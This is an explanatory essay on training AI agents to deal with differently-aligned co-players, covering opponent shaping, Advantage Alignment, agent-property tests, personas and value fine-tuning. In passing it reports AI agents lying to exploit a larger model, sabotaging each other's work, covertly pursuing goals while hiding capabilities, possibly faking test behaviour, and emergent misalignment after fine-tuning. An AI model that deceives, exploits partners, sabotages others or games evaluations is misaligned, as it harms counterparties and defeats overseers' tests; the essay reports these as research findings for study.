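Two ablations, experiments that each remove one ingredient, support this explanation. In one, the experimenters took the simple co-players out of the pool, and the learners ended up defecting against each other under both algorithms. The A2C result is cleaner evidence, because for Predictive Policy Improvement the experimenters also replaced the games used for the initial training with random moves.

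The other ablation kept the varied pool but gave the trainee, at the start of each game, either the simple co-player's five probabilities or a signal that the co-player was another learner. The learners again ended in mutual defection. Evidently variety alone is not enough, and the trainee also has to work out for itself what kind of co-player it is facing. A likely reason is that a trainee with labels can learn one policy for simple co-players and a separate one for learners, so nothing it learns from the simple co-players has to affect how it treats a learner. This matters when designing such training, because labelling the simulated agents might seem harmless.

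Weis and colleagues are optimistic that the result will scale up. They reason that language models already learn in context and train on very diverse data, so standard methods alone might produce cooperation. But they trained tiny networks on a single game with two possible moves. Random probabilities are an easy way to vary the co-players in that game, but there is no equally simple way to create a varied set of coffee suppliers.

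### A different learning rule

Language models pick up cooperative habits from human text and from later training. Piche and colleagues tested whether these habits survive ordinary reinforcement learning in which each agent maximises its own points. They used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds.

One is the prisoner's dilemma with the usual points. The players see the moves as A and B, and the instructions don't name the game, so a model can't simply recall what it has read about it.

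In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both can see all the values. They simultaneously state how many of each item they want. If their claims for an item total more than ten, the game divides it in proportion to the claims. Suppose hats are worth 10 points each to Alice and 1 to Bob. If Bob leaves them all to Alice, she gets 100 points. If both claim all ten, each gets five, and together they earn only 55. Bob is better off claiming hats in any single round, but both players gain over time if they leave each item to whoever values it more.

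Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. The players divide ten coins, and each has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values the coins more. Each player sends one message and then claims a share of the coins, and both hands become public before the next round. The players do best if they tell the truth about their hands and let the winner take the coins, but a player can also lie or claim all ten.

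Ordinary training produced greedy agents in all three games, using models from Alibaba, Meta and Google with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, then gradually fell to that level. In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to claim every item, even those they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then both claimed all the coins.

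Greedy agents can do well against a more trusting partner. Piche and colleagues trained one in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose weights are public and which did not learn during the experiment. The agent learned to exploit the larger model, sometimes by misstating which hand beats which to pass off a losing hand as a winning one. In the example they show, the larger model reasoned about the arithmetic and did not consider that its partner might be lying. They got the same result with GPT-5 nano, a small closed model, though they ran that experiment only once because of the cost. Both OpenAI models were set to low reasoning effort, so we can't tell from these results how a stronger model would do with time to think. The results do show that the choice of training partner matters, since agents that trained against copies of themselves were honest about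 their hands.

Rewarding agents for both players' total points doesn't solve the problem. In Trust-and-Split, this produced agents that cooperated perfectly with each other, but greedy agents easily exploited them.

Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for small networks. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than what the agent would earn on average from the same situation. To estimate it, Piche and colleagues play a group of games with identical random events and compare the points an agent earns in one game with its average in the others. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

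A₁(t) + β · γ · A₂(t) · [γ · A₁(t−1) + γ² · A₁(t−2) + …].

The first term is ordinary self-interest. A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage in the same round, so it is positive when the round went well for the other agent. The sum in square brackets measures how well the agent itself did in earlier rounds. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so recent rounds count for more. The constant β (unrelated to the β in the Google formula) sets the weight of the entire added term, and β = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

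The product of the last two parts creates reciprocity. If the agent has been doing well, the added term reinforces actions that help the other agent. If the agent has been doing badly, the sum in brackets is negative, so the added term reinforces actions that hurt the other agent.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's advantage in the previous round was +2, perhaps because its partner cooperated, and there were no earlier rounds, the addition is 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 4.86. The total is −1 + 4.86 = 3.86, so training makes cooperation more likely in that situation. If the previous round's advantage was −2, the total is −1 − 4.86 = −5.86, and training makes cooperation less likely. An agent that learns both responses plays something like tit-for-tat.

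This method needs far less computation than LOLA and doesn't use the co-player's parameters, but it does need the co-player's advantages, and therefore its rewards. A developer who built the co-player and chose its goal knows those rewards, but one training against a rival's agent would have to guess them. The agent doesn't need this information after training.

Piche and colleagues also kept a buffer of the trainee's past versions. The trainee played against one of these half the time, chosen at random, and against its current self otherwise. This prevented it from becoming good only against its latest version.

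Agents trained this way did well with every partner they were tested with. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with players that always cooperate. Against a player that always defects, they lost only the first round and then defected too. In Split No-Comm, they earned about 86% of the full-cooperation payoff when playing with copies of themselves, according to an earlier version of the paper. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with the agents trained on total points and almost always defected against the greedy ones.

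The most demanding test was to freeze an Advantage Alignment agent and train a new greedy learner against it in Trust-and-Split. The greedy learner could have found a weakness, as the earlier one had with the OpenAI models, but it learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most reward.

In both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended at the payoff for constant defection, and the test with the greedy learner used only the six successful agents from Trust-and-Split. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a technical fault that degraded the models' language, so better engineering might remove them. The method also requires tuning β. If β is too small, agents learn to play greedily. If it is too large, an agent can increase the added term by making its own advantages negative, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. The best value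 ranged from 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split.

Shaping can also lead language models to exploit each other. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained language models to influence how their co-players learned in simple repeated games. In some games the shaping agent led play to an outcome that mainly benefited itself, and in others to one that was better for both. So a developer who uses shaping still has to check whether the resulting agent exploits its co-players.

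### What repairs self-play

Both groups find that ordinary reinforcement learning against a similar learner ends in mutual defection, but they disagree about the remedy. Weis and colleagues consider special learning rules unnecessary, and they list Advantage Alignment among the methods that make rigid assumptions about how the co-player learns. When Piche and colleagues switched off the added term by setting β to 0 but kept the buffer of past selves, the agents failed to learn to cooperate in all three runs, so the variety that past selves provide was not enough.

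| Co-players in training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Learning rule with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| A similar learner or the trainee's current self | Weis and colleagues, Piche and colleagues: mutual defection | Foerster and colleagues: mostly cooperation |
| The trainee's current and past selves | Piche and colleagues: no cooperation | Piche and colleagues: cooperation in most runs |
| A similar learner and random simple players | Weis and colleagues: cooperation | Neither group tried this |

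The results are compatible, because a buffer of past selves offers much less variety than a pool of random strategies. If the early versions of a language model are generous and don't retaliate, the trainee does better by defecting against them. It becomes greedy, and the buffer then fills up with greedy versions. Few of them would reward cooperation or punish defection. By contrast, about one in eight of the simplest random players does this strongly enough to make cooperation the better choice, and the trainee has to find out which ones.

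Settling the disagreement would require training language models with ordinary reinforcement learning against a pool that includes many different reciprocating strategies, which neither group did. So far, the evidence from language models favours changing the learning rule, and the evidence for varying the co-players comes from small networks in one simple game.

The two methods also produce agents that behave differently toward a co-player that cooperates whatever they do. The Google agents take advantage of it, while the Advantage Alignment agents cooperate with it. A company that cares only about its own profit might prefer the Google agents' behavior, but its customers and trading partners would not.

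### How realistic the co-players are

Both sets of co-players fall well short of the six requirements. The simple players in the Google experiment have no goals. One that defects nine times out of ten will keep doing so even if it loses every point in the game. The learners in both studies do have goals, since each wants points for itself, much as the café chain and the roaster each want a good price. But the trainee has the same kind of goal. None of the learners cares about fairness, wants to do harm or follows a rule that its principal insists on. In Mila's Advantage Alignment training, all the co-players are versions of the trainee.

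These learners are about as competent as the trainee and adapt during a game, while the simple players are less competent and react only to the last round. The games give players little chance to conceal anything. The prisoner's dilemma has no messages, and everyone's values are public in Split No-Comm. Trust-and-Split allows lies but exposes them at the end of each round, whereas a real supplier can hide its lowest price for years.

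The Google pool covers one small class of strategies very well, those for a single game that depend only on the previous round. The Mila pool covers only versions of the trainee from its own training. Both groups split the trainee's games evenly between two kinds of co-player, which is reasonable for an experiment but isn't an estimate of the mix an agent would meet in a real market.

An optimist can reply that these shortcomings make the results encouraging, because the agents learned to reward cooperation and to stop cooperating with partners that exploit them, even without realistic co-players. Such a general skill might also help an agent with partners nobody thought to simulate. The argument is strongest where the right response depends mainly on how the other agent has just behaved. It is weaker for the coffee purchase, where the café chain's agent also has to judge whether a supplier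 that has cooperated so far is telling the truth about its lowest price.

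## The case for real co-players, later learning or tests of agent properties

If simulated suppliers are too unlike real ones, the café chain could train its agent against the agents that suppliers use, or let it keep learning once it meets them. Another proposal is to rely less on simulating whole encounters and to separately measure the properties of an agent that determine how its encounters go.

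### Training against the real systems

Two of Clifton's four sources of co-players use other developers' systems, either as copies with private information masked or through a shared simulator. Developers then don't have to guess a rival agent's goals or how well it bargains.

Copies could be useful beyond training. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites earlier work on agents that can read each other's source code or neural network weights. Such agents can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player runs a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical and defects otherwise. Two such players get 3 points each. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets only 1, because the programs no longer match and the other player defects too.

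According to the same paper, full transparency is often unrealistic. Masking may not reassure a company with secrets to protect. Suppose the roaster hands over a copy of its agent with its lowest price, $8, removed. The café chain can enter different lowest prices, run thousands of negotiations, and discover that the agent always opens at one and a half times its lowest price. When the real agent opens at $12, the chain knows it would accept $8. Masking the price still exposes the rule the agent uses to turn that price into behaviour, and the trainee needs to practise against that rule.

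A shared simulator reveals less, since each developer sees only the other agent's messages and can't change its settings. But the roaster chooses which agent to connect, and that agent might bargain differently from the one it will release. Developers who train together may also settle on conventions that outsiders don't share, which is the weakness of self-play on a larger scale. If the trainees set prices for rival shops, they might learn to keep prices high together.

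Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered Clifton's post in 2020. He expected developers to guard the code of such powerful agents closely, so he doubted they would exchange copies unless people campaigned for it. When Clifton suggested coordinated training in simulations, Kokotajlo thought it possible but unlikely without special effort. He thought developers would distrust a rival's proposal and might not care about the problem it was meant to solve.

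Anyone who pays can send messages to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and get replies, even though these companies keep the code of their strongest models secret. A trainee needs little more than those replies from a co-player. Piche and colleagues trained an agent this way against OpenAI's closed GPT-5 nano. For a company that builds competing models, the main obstacle to training this way is now the terms of use.

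OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers forbids them to use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. However, customers may build models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell them, and may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid services. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, still refer to that agreement. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) also forbid using the service to develop competing models.

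Anthropic's wording is broader. Its *Usage Policy*, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, forbids using outputs to train an AI model without the company's authorisation. The help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is more permissive about models that don't compete with Anthropic's, such as tools that classify or summarise text, but it rules out general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation.

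These rules seem intended to prevent copying. The examples in Anthropic's policy are scraping and distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. A trainee that bargains with a rival's model learns from the price it ends up paying, not by imitating that model. Still, every offer the rival's model makes is an output, and the developer uses it to develop a model, so the wording probably covers this case too. The café chain is in a better position than an AI company, at least with OpenAI and Google, because an agent that only buys coffee hardly competes with their products. The companies that build the most capable agents therefore have the greatest need for their rivals' permission.

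Even with permission to train, a developer may struggle to cast a rival's model as a truly malicious supplier. Anthropic also forbids customers to bypass its models' guardrails without authorisation, for example by instructing a model to produce harmful output.

Developers can run models with public weights, such as GPT-OSS-120B, on their own machines, so they avoid the terms attached to paid interfaces. But the most capable models are closed.

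Rivals have been more willing to cooperate on testing. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Kokotajlo was therefore too pessimistic about testing when he expected mutual distrust. But letting a rival test a finished model is a smaller concession than letting it train against that model, possibly for millions of games, and learn how to beat it.

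Even unlimited access to a rival's model would not fully solve the problem, because the model is only one part of the agent. The roaster's agent also has instructions, private information and perhaps special tools. If the café chain trained against the roaster's model, its training partner would have realistic skill and habits, but the chain would still have to invent the roaster's instructions. Those instructions contain much of what makes the agent differently aligned, so the chain would still be simulating a supplier's goals.

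### Learning after deployment

Kokotajlo also expected developers to stop treating training and deployment as separate stages. Powerful systems would keep learning while in use, and if several developers had such systems, the systems would learn from each other. Practice against copies might then matter only early on.

Ofer, another commenter on Clifton's post, thought that some very powerful agents, such as algorithms that trade on financial markets or choose what people see on social media, might train only on real-world data. Ofer argued that these fields are hard to simulate and offer strong economic incentives to train on real-world data. When a trading algorithm buys a share, other algorithms react, the price moves, and the first algorithm can learn from the resulting profit or loss. Its developer doesn't have to build the other traders because they are already in the market. Akbir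 Khan made a related prediction in 2022, that companies would release systems partly to collect more data and that the systems would improve much faster once in use.

Learning from real encounters solves the problem of the mismatched pools, because the agent meets co-players in their deployment proportions, Q(σ), and so improves its deployment return, D(π), directly. The co-players' goals and competence are real, and so are the ways they adapt and conceal things. If the roaster replaces its agent, the café chain's training data change immediately.

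In reply to Ofer, Anthony DiGiovanni doubted that real data would be enough. When other labs' systems are new, there is little accurate data on how they behave. Later, rapid improvement would keep making the data out of date. Developers also have strategic reasons not to build agents that a rival could learn to predict from their past behaviour. DiGiovanni therefore expected developers to need simulations or direct coordination at first. Even with plentiful data, they would have to add game-theoretic models and adjust the data for changes in the agents.

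The first two problems are more serious when encounters accumulate slowly. Suppose the café chain's agent needs 1,000 negotiations to learn to handle a new kind of supplier's agent, and it conducts 50 a week. Learning then takes 20 weeks. If suppliers replace their agents every 12 weeks, the chain's agent completes only 600 negotiations before it has to start again, so it never finishes learning. A trading algorithm that makes thousands of trades a day would hardly be delayed, which is why Ofer's examples are the most favourable ones. Agents that adapt within a single encounter need far less new data, but those in Weis and colleagues' experiment acquired this ability by training against a varied pool of simulated players.

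More data would not resolve DiGiovanni's third objection, and any learning from other agents carries a related danger. Press and Dyson's simulations showed that ordinary learners can be extorted. A supplier's agent could extort a buyer's agent that adjusts its policy after every deal, by making each small concession slightly more profitable than refusing. The buyer's agent would need to resist such pressure from its first day in the market, so it would have to learn how beforehand.

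Clifton worried most about high-stakes situations that agents rarely encounter. Suppose one negotiation in 5,000 takes place after a frost has ruined the harvest and suppliers are threatening to break their contracts. An agent that conducts 500 negotiations a year will face this about once a decade, and the chain may lose a season's coffee the first time. Developers can simulate the same crisis a thousand times before release. Clifton suggested combining both approaches, with the people overseeing different systems coordinating to fine-tune them in simulations of such encounters, even after deployment. Kokotajlo thought rivals would distrust this proposal.

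Developers can't always learn from their models' real encounters. OpenAI promises business customers that it won't use their content to improve its services unless they explicitly agree. Google makes a similar promise for paid use of Gemini, though it uses content from the unpaid version to improve its products. By default, then, the company that built the model learns nothing from a paying café chain's negotiations. The chain can learn from its own records, but it sees only a small part of the market.

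Learning during deployment works best where encounters are frequent and mistakes do little harm. It can correct the mix of co-players used in training and add ones that the developer missed. It is a poor way to prepare for the first meeting with a new agent, or for a crisis that may happen only once.

### Measuring properties one at a time

Cecilia Elena Tilli proposes a different approach in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), warning in the subtitle that "another round of Prisoner's Dilemma is unlikely to be helpful". Tilli writes mainly about evaluating agents, but the criticism also applies to developers who use such games to judge whether training has worked.

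Simple games are easy to score but hard to generalise from. Complex games are closer to real life but make it hard to tell a cooperative agent from one that merely reasons well. Language models are also sensitive to how a situation is described, and their training data probably covers the famous games. They may behave differently when they recognise a test.

Tilli's most important objection is that apparent cooperation may be strategic incompetence. A model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma might care about the other player, or it might have failed to notice that defecting would earn a higher reward. Either kind of model gets the same score, but the second may start defecting once it becomes more capable. A developer who had tested Piche and colleagues' models only at the start, before ordinary training made them greedy, would have been wrongly reassured.

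Tilli supported this objection with research from 2024 that found language models weren't very strategic or goal-oriented. That is less true now, as the sabotage in Anthropic's translation experiment shows. But the outcome is still hard to interpret. We can't tell from the truces that Mythos 5 reached in that experiment whether the model dislikes conflict or has worked out that fighting wastes time. The difference would matter in a situation where fighting is advantageous.

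Some researchers have tried to improve tests based on simple games instead. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) starts from all games with two players and two moves each, derives a small set of basic strategic structures from them, and matches AI risks to each structure. The aim is to cover failures such as miscoordination, which earlier benchmarks often missed because they used a single game or only social dilemmas. Even with better coverage, we still can't tell why a model chose its move.

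Tilli would split the work into two kinds of study. The first would examine how a property affects the outcome of encounters. An example is the finding that agents reach more sustainable outcomes if they consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. The second would measure how far a particular agent has that property, as in a set of questions that tests how well language models reason about decision theory. With enough results of both kinds, a developer could use an agent's measured properties to predict how it will fare.

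The proposal groups these properties into five clusters, based on a workshop at a 2025 retreat on cooperative AI. The table gives one property from each cluster, with a question a developer might ask about the café chain's agent.

| Cluster | Example of a property | Question about the café chain's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | How much the agent discounts future rewards | Would it lose a reliable supplier to save 20 cents a kilo today? |
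| Modelling itself and others | What it assumes about unknown agents | Does it believe a new supplier's stated lowest price? |
| Communication and commitments | Whether it keeps commitments at a cost to itself | Does it honour a deal at $10 after someone offers $9? |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Whether it helps to enforce norms between others | Does it avoid suppliers that have cheated other buyers? |
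| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | How easy it is to exploit | Does it raise its bid whenever a supplier invents a rival bidder? |

Tilli's list of properties includes skill at persuasion and at coercion, because these also help predict what happens when agents meet. Tilli doesn't claim that all the listed properties are good.

The main advantage is that a developer can test one property with many different tasks. To find out whether the chain's agent is easy to exploit, the developer can vary the lie, the product and the wording, and check that the result doesn't depend on any one of them. Tilli also expects at least some of these tasks to be harder to recognise as tests than a full simulated dilemma. Liang and Xu's finding about patience, from the first cluster, offers some support for this approach. However, the experimenters set the agents' patience themselves, in negotiations with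 a fixed form. Measuring an unfamiliar agent's patience and predicting its behaviour in an open market would be much harder.

One difficulty is that the effect of a property can depend on the partner. An agent that plays tit-for-tat soon returns to steady cooperation after a mistake if its partner is patient and forgiving. If its partner is a copy of itself, a single mistaken defection leads the two to take turns defecting, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Measuring how readily the agent retaliates wouldn't be enough to tell these cases apart.

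Tilli acknowledges that properties overlap and that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. A reworked version of the proposal, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds "interactive properties" that appear only in relation to other agents. To measure these, a tester has to supply the other agents and decide what they want and how capable they are. This approach therefore also involves co-players with different values.

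The same problem arises with large groups. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that a society of agents is more than a larger collection of individuals and needs study in its own right. They think a valid model of such a society needs agents with individual objectives, rules and governance, autonomy, and sufficient scale and complexity, and they find that existing multi-agent systems have only some of these features. If they are right, neither a list of properties nor a two-player training game would be enough to predict what happens when thousands of agents share a market.

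For such populations, it may be easier to change the situation than the agents. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) points out that making each agent safe requires knowing or controlling what it will want, which is hard at scale. The alternative is to change what the environment rewards, what it reveals, and what agents can gain from one another. The paper models the Hugging Face attack mathematically, using four parameters to describe the agents. It proves that if one feature of the environment has a particular value, no agent in the model ever attacks, whatever those four parameters are. In the coffee trade, holding back payment until someone inspects the delivery removes most of the profit from cheating, whatever kind of agent the supplier uses. But a developer preparing an agent for other people's markets often can't set the rules there.

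Tilli also accepts that a poorly defined or missing property could undermine the whole analysis. Simulated encounters are still useful for finding such problems. Researchers can predict how agents with certain measured properties will behave together, then run the simulation to check. If the prediction fails, the list of properties or the measurements need work. Tilli distinguishes this use of simulation from judging an agent by the simulation's outcome.

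### From measured to trained dispositions

If tests show that the chain's agent is easy to exploit, the developer still has to change it, most obviously by fine-tuning it on situations in which suppliers try to exploit it. Lukas Finnveden examines the limits of this method in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024). He wants AI systems to have dispositions that would make their dealings with other powerful actors go better, even if their developers have failed to align them. Those dispositions would matter most in strange future situations where humans no longer fully control the systems. Such situations are hard to present in training, so it isn't clear that fine-tuning would carry over to them. The same doubt applies to a buyer's agent that will one day face suppliers' agents more capable than any its developer can run.

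Finnveden suspects that fine-tuning sometimes produces a shallow fix that works only in cases like those a developer can test. He would trust a disposition somewhat more if it appeared without much fine-tuning, for instance after a change to the pretraining data. To see why, suppose half of 100 models have a robust disposition and always pass a test for it, while each of the others has a 10% chance of passing. Then the 50 robust models and about 5 others pass, so about 91% of the passing models are robust. If the developer instead fine-tunes every model on the test situations until it passes, all 100 pass, and only 50% of them are robust.

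This reasoning favours properties that are simple enough to appear without a targeted search. Finnveden mentions an absence of spite as a possible example, and considers human values far too complex. One fallback, which he calls a "hail-mary effort", would be to train several models under different conditions and release the one that does best on the tests. The more models a developer tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck. With the numbers above, if five models all lack the robust disposition, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The models might also work out what the test is for and fake the right behaviour.

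Finnveden recommends that developers who do fine-tune run experiments to see how far the results carry over. They could vary the training data, compare learning from examples with reinforcement learning, and deliberately test in situations that differ from training in several ways. For the café chain, that could mean training the agent against suppliers that lie about their lowest price, then testing it against ones that are honest about the price but hide a fee in the contract.

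## Can capable agents with chosen values be built?

Even a developer who relies on tests needs agents to play suppliers that lie about their price or hide a fee. The developer can build such an agent by changing what it earns reward for, describing a character to it in a prompt, or fine-tuning an existing model on examples of the values it should have. Writing a prompt takes minutes, while the other two methods each require a training run.

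### Changing the reward

An agent that trains only on its own points learns to care only about its own points. To get agents that care about others to different degrees, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed a measure from psychology. Social value orientation (SVO) describes how a person weighs other people's gains against their own. McKee and colleagues express it as an angle:

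θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward).

Each agent has a target angle θ* and trains to maximise

U = r − w · |θ* − θ|,

where r is its own reward and w sets the cost of missing the target. An agent with a target of 0° wants all the reward for itself, one with 45° wants equal shares, and one with 90° wants everything to go to the others.

Suppose the roaster's agent has a target of 45°, with w = 0.2 and angles in degrees. At $11 a kilo, the roaster gains $3 and the café chain $1, so θ = arctan(1/3) ≈ 18.4° and U ≈ 3 − 0.2 × 26.6 ≈ −2.3. At $10, each side gains $2, so θ = 45° and U = 2. The agent therefore prefers the lower price. With a target of 0°, it would score −0.7 at $11 and −7 at $10, so it would push the price up.

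The formula rewards a particular ratio between the two sides' gains, which isn't the same as concern for the other side. If a larger contract brings the roaster $3 and the chain $6, the 45° agent scores −0.7 and turns it down for the deal that brings each of them $2. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) used a different formula, r · cos θ* + (others' average reward) · sin θ*, which counts the other side's gains directly. Under that formula, the 45° agent takes the larger contract, and it is indifferent between $10 and $11 because the two gains add up to $4 either way.

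McKee and colleagues used two games to train populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In one game, apples grow back only if the players leave some in each patch. The other is a version of the river-cleaning game that Meulemans and colleagues later used. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average.

Populations made up entirely of 90° agents gathered the most apples in the first game, but a few agents ended up with most of them, since someone had to take the apples even though every agent wanted the others to gain. The median agent did better in mixed populations than in uniform ones, with returns of 27.8 versus 15.8 in the first game and 14.4 versus 4.2 in the river game. Variety wasn't enough by itself in the river game, where mixed populations with an average target of 45° or less produced almost nothing, while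 those averaging 75° produced more than any other population.

The agents' behaviour followed their targets, which is what matters for building co-players. Agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and more often spared the last apple in a patch, although they acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. Madhushani and colleagues found that four selfish agents learned to play almost identically, while agents with targets from −15° (giving up reward to hurt the other player) to 75° played in clearly different ways.

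Although these agents had different goals, each one in Madhushani and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what its partner did. A selfish trainee that practised against them learned to defect every time, because nothing it did would change their behaviour.

These agents were small networks that could each play only one game, so they could not have played the part of a coffee supplier. Developers can now apply the same idea to language models. Piche and colleagues trained greedy agents by rewarding each model only for its own points, and one learned to lie when lying earned it more points. Reward training can therefore produce a capable and deceptive opponent, at least on the task used in training. Other researchers have skipped the training and described the orientation to a model in its prompt.

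### Prompting a persona

A persona is a character assigned to a model in its prompt. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) used personas to create conflicts of value. They had a Gemini model write 1,100 dilemmas, from a hospital with one ventilator and two dying patients to a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas. They also wrote 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that minimises cost and one that maximises quality.

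The trainee was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. For each dilemma, it played one persona and a frozen copy of itself played the other, and the two had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. The trainee then wrote up the result. GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed and scored the write-up from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", an ideal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A negotiation without agreement scored 0. The trainee held eight negotiations per dilemma, and training reinforced what it had said in those that scored above the average of the eight.

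During training, the share of test negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A separate judge, GPT-5.2, rated the trained model's solutions better than the original model's in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on how the models generated text. Scores in mathematics, science and following instructions barely changed.

The trainee got better at settling disputes, but its opponents had little reason to hold out. The prompt told both sides to pursue their persona's goal, take account of the other side's goal and increase Collective Agency, but only the last of these earned reward. If seven of the eight negotiations in a group end in agreement and score 4, and the eighth fails and scores 0, the failure falls 3.5 points below the group's average while each success is only 0.5 above it. Training therefore strongly discourages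 refusing a deal, even one that the persona ought to refuse. The 91% agreement rate at the start also suggests that the personas weren't very stubborn. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

A café chain that trained its agent this way would have a good mediator, but it would learn less about how the agent handles a roaster that actually wants $11.

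### Whether a persona lasts

Language models play selfish and villainous characters less well than good ones. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had leading models of that year play 800 fictional characters, and used language models to deduct points for each lapse from the character's personality. Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The drop at egoists is the most worrying, because a supplier's agent that wants a high price is an egoist and rarely a villain. The models did worst with deceitful and manipulative traits, and often replaced scheming with open aggression. A simulated supplier that should bluff quietly about its lowest price might therefore become openly hostile instead. However, the study tested only acting, and a model that acts poorly can still bargain well.

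Their characters also had to last for only one scene. Over longer stretches, an assigned character or goal tends to weaken. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated goal drift in language model agents by putting them in situations where pursuing one objective ruled out another. Every agent drifted further from its assigned goal when the task was long and required it to adapt, and when someone pressed it to change course, conditions that are all present in a hard negotiation.

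Personas often drift towards the model's ordinary manner. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models held 100-turn conversations. Those told to be cold grew warmer, and those told to be sarcastic grew less hostile. Arguing may increase the drift, since *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that agents' personas became less stable when their instructions encouraged debate. But *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports the opposite drift in conversations about therapy and philosophy, where models move away from their usual assistant character. They mostly keep that character when they help with code or writing.

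Newer models still drift from their assigned personas. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations in which four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD. Repeating the full persona during the conversation reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. The most effective remedy was a second model that checked for lapses and wrote specific corrections, which reduced drift by 87%. Playing a student differs from defending a price, but this remedy should be easy to apply to a simulated supplier because the developer controls everything the supplier reads.

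Prompted goals can also persist too strongly. Anthropic's three translating agents sabotaged one another's work when only a prompt set them against each other. *Technical Report* also cites experiments from 2024 in which leading models, given a strong goal in the prompt, pursued it covertly and hid their capabilities. How long a persona lasts seems to depend on the model, the goal and the length of the encounter, so a developer has to measure it for each simulated supplier.

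### Fine-tuning different values into a model

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the values don't depend on an instruction whose effect fades. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, began with GPT-4o. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, the model opened with cooperation 97% of the time, compared with 30% for human players, and it hardly reacted when the payoffs changed. Cooperation stayed high even when the model was prompted to be purely self-interested.

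Lu and colleagues then wrote 400 worked examples of the game for each of two characters. The rational one maximises its own expected points. The moral one maximises

(1 − κ) · (points against the partner it expects) + κ · (points if its partner acted as it does),

with κ = 0.5. The second half of the formula asks, in the spirit of Kant, what would happen if everyone behaved this way.

After fine-tuning, the rational agent never returned its partner's cooperation, whereas the original model had done so 98% of the time. The moral agent always returned it in five versions of the game but only 32% of the time in the sixth. In that version, mutual cooperation gives each player 45 points, while a lone defector gets 90 and its partner 10. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, a player equally likely to be in either position would average (10 + 90)/2 = 50 points,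 which is more than 45. The low rate of cooperation in the sixth version therefore fits the moral rule, so the agent had learned more than a habit of cooperating.

The new values also affected behavior in a task outside the training. In a simulated market with two sellers and a prompt that stressed competition, the rational agent charged the competitive price, the moral agent charged less, and the original GPT-4o charged a little more. Short factual answers stayed about as accurate as before, so the model kept at least that ability.

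However, the fine-tuning didn't install exactly the intended values. The rational agent always opened with cooperation, even when its stated beliefs about its partner implied that it would earn about 28 points by cooperating and 50 by defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that this came from their training examples, many of which they had picked because opening with cooperation was the best move. A developer who trains a supplier on a narrow set of negotiations could easily make the same mistake.

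Sometimes the values spread much further than intended. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning models on insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same effect after fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the model became less honest. Adjusting its internal activity towards honesty reduced the share to 21–24%.

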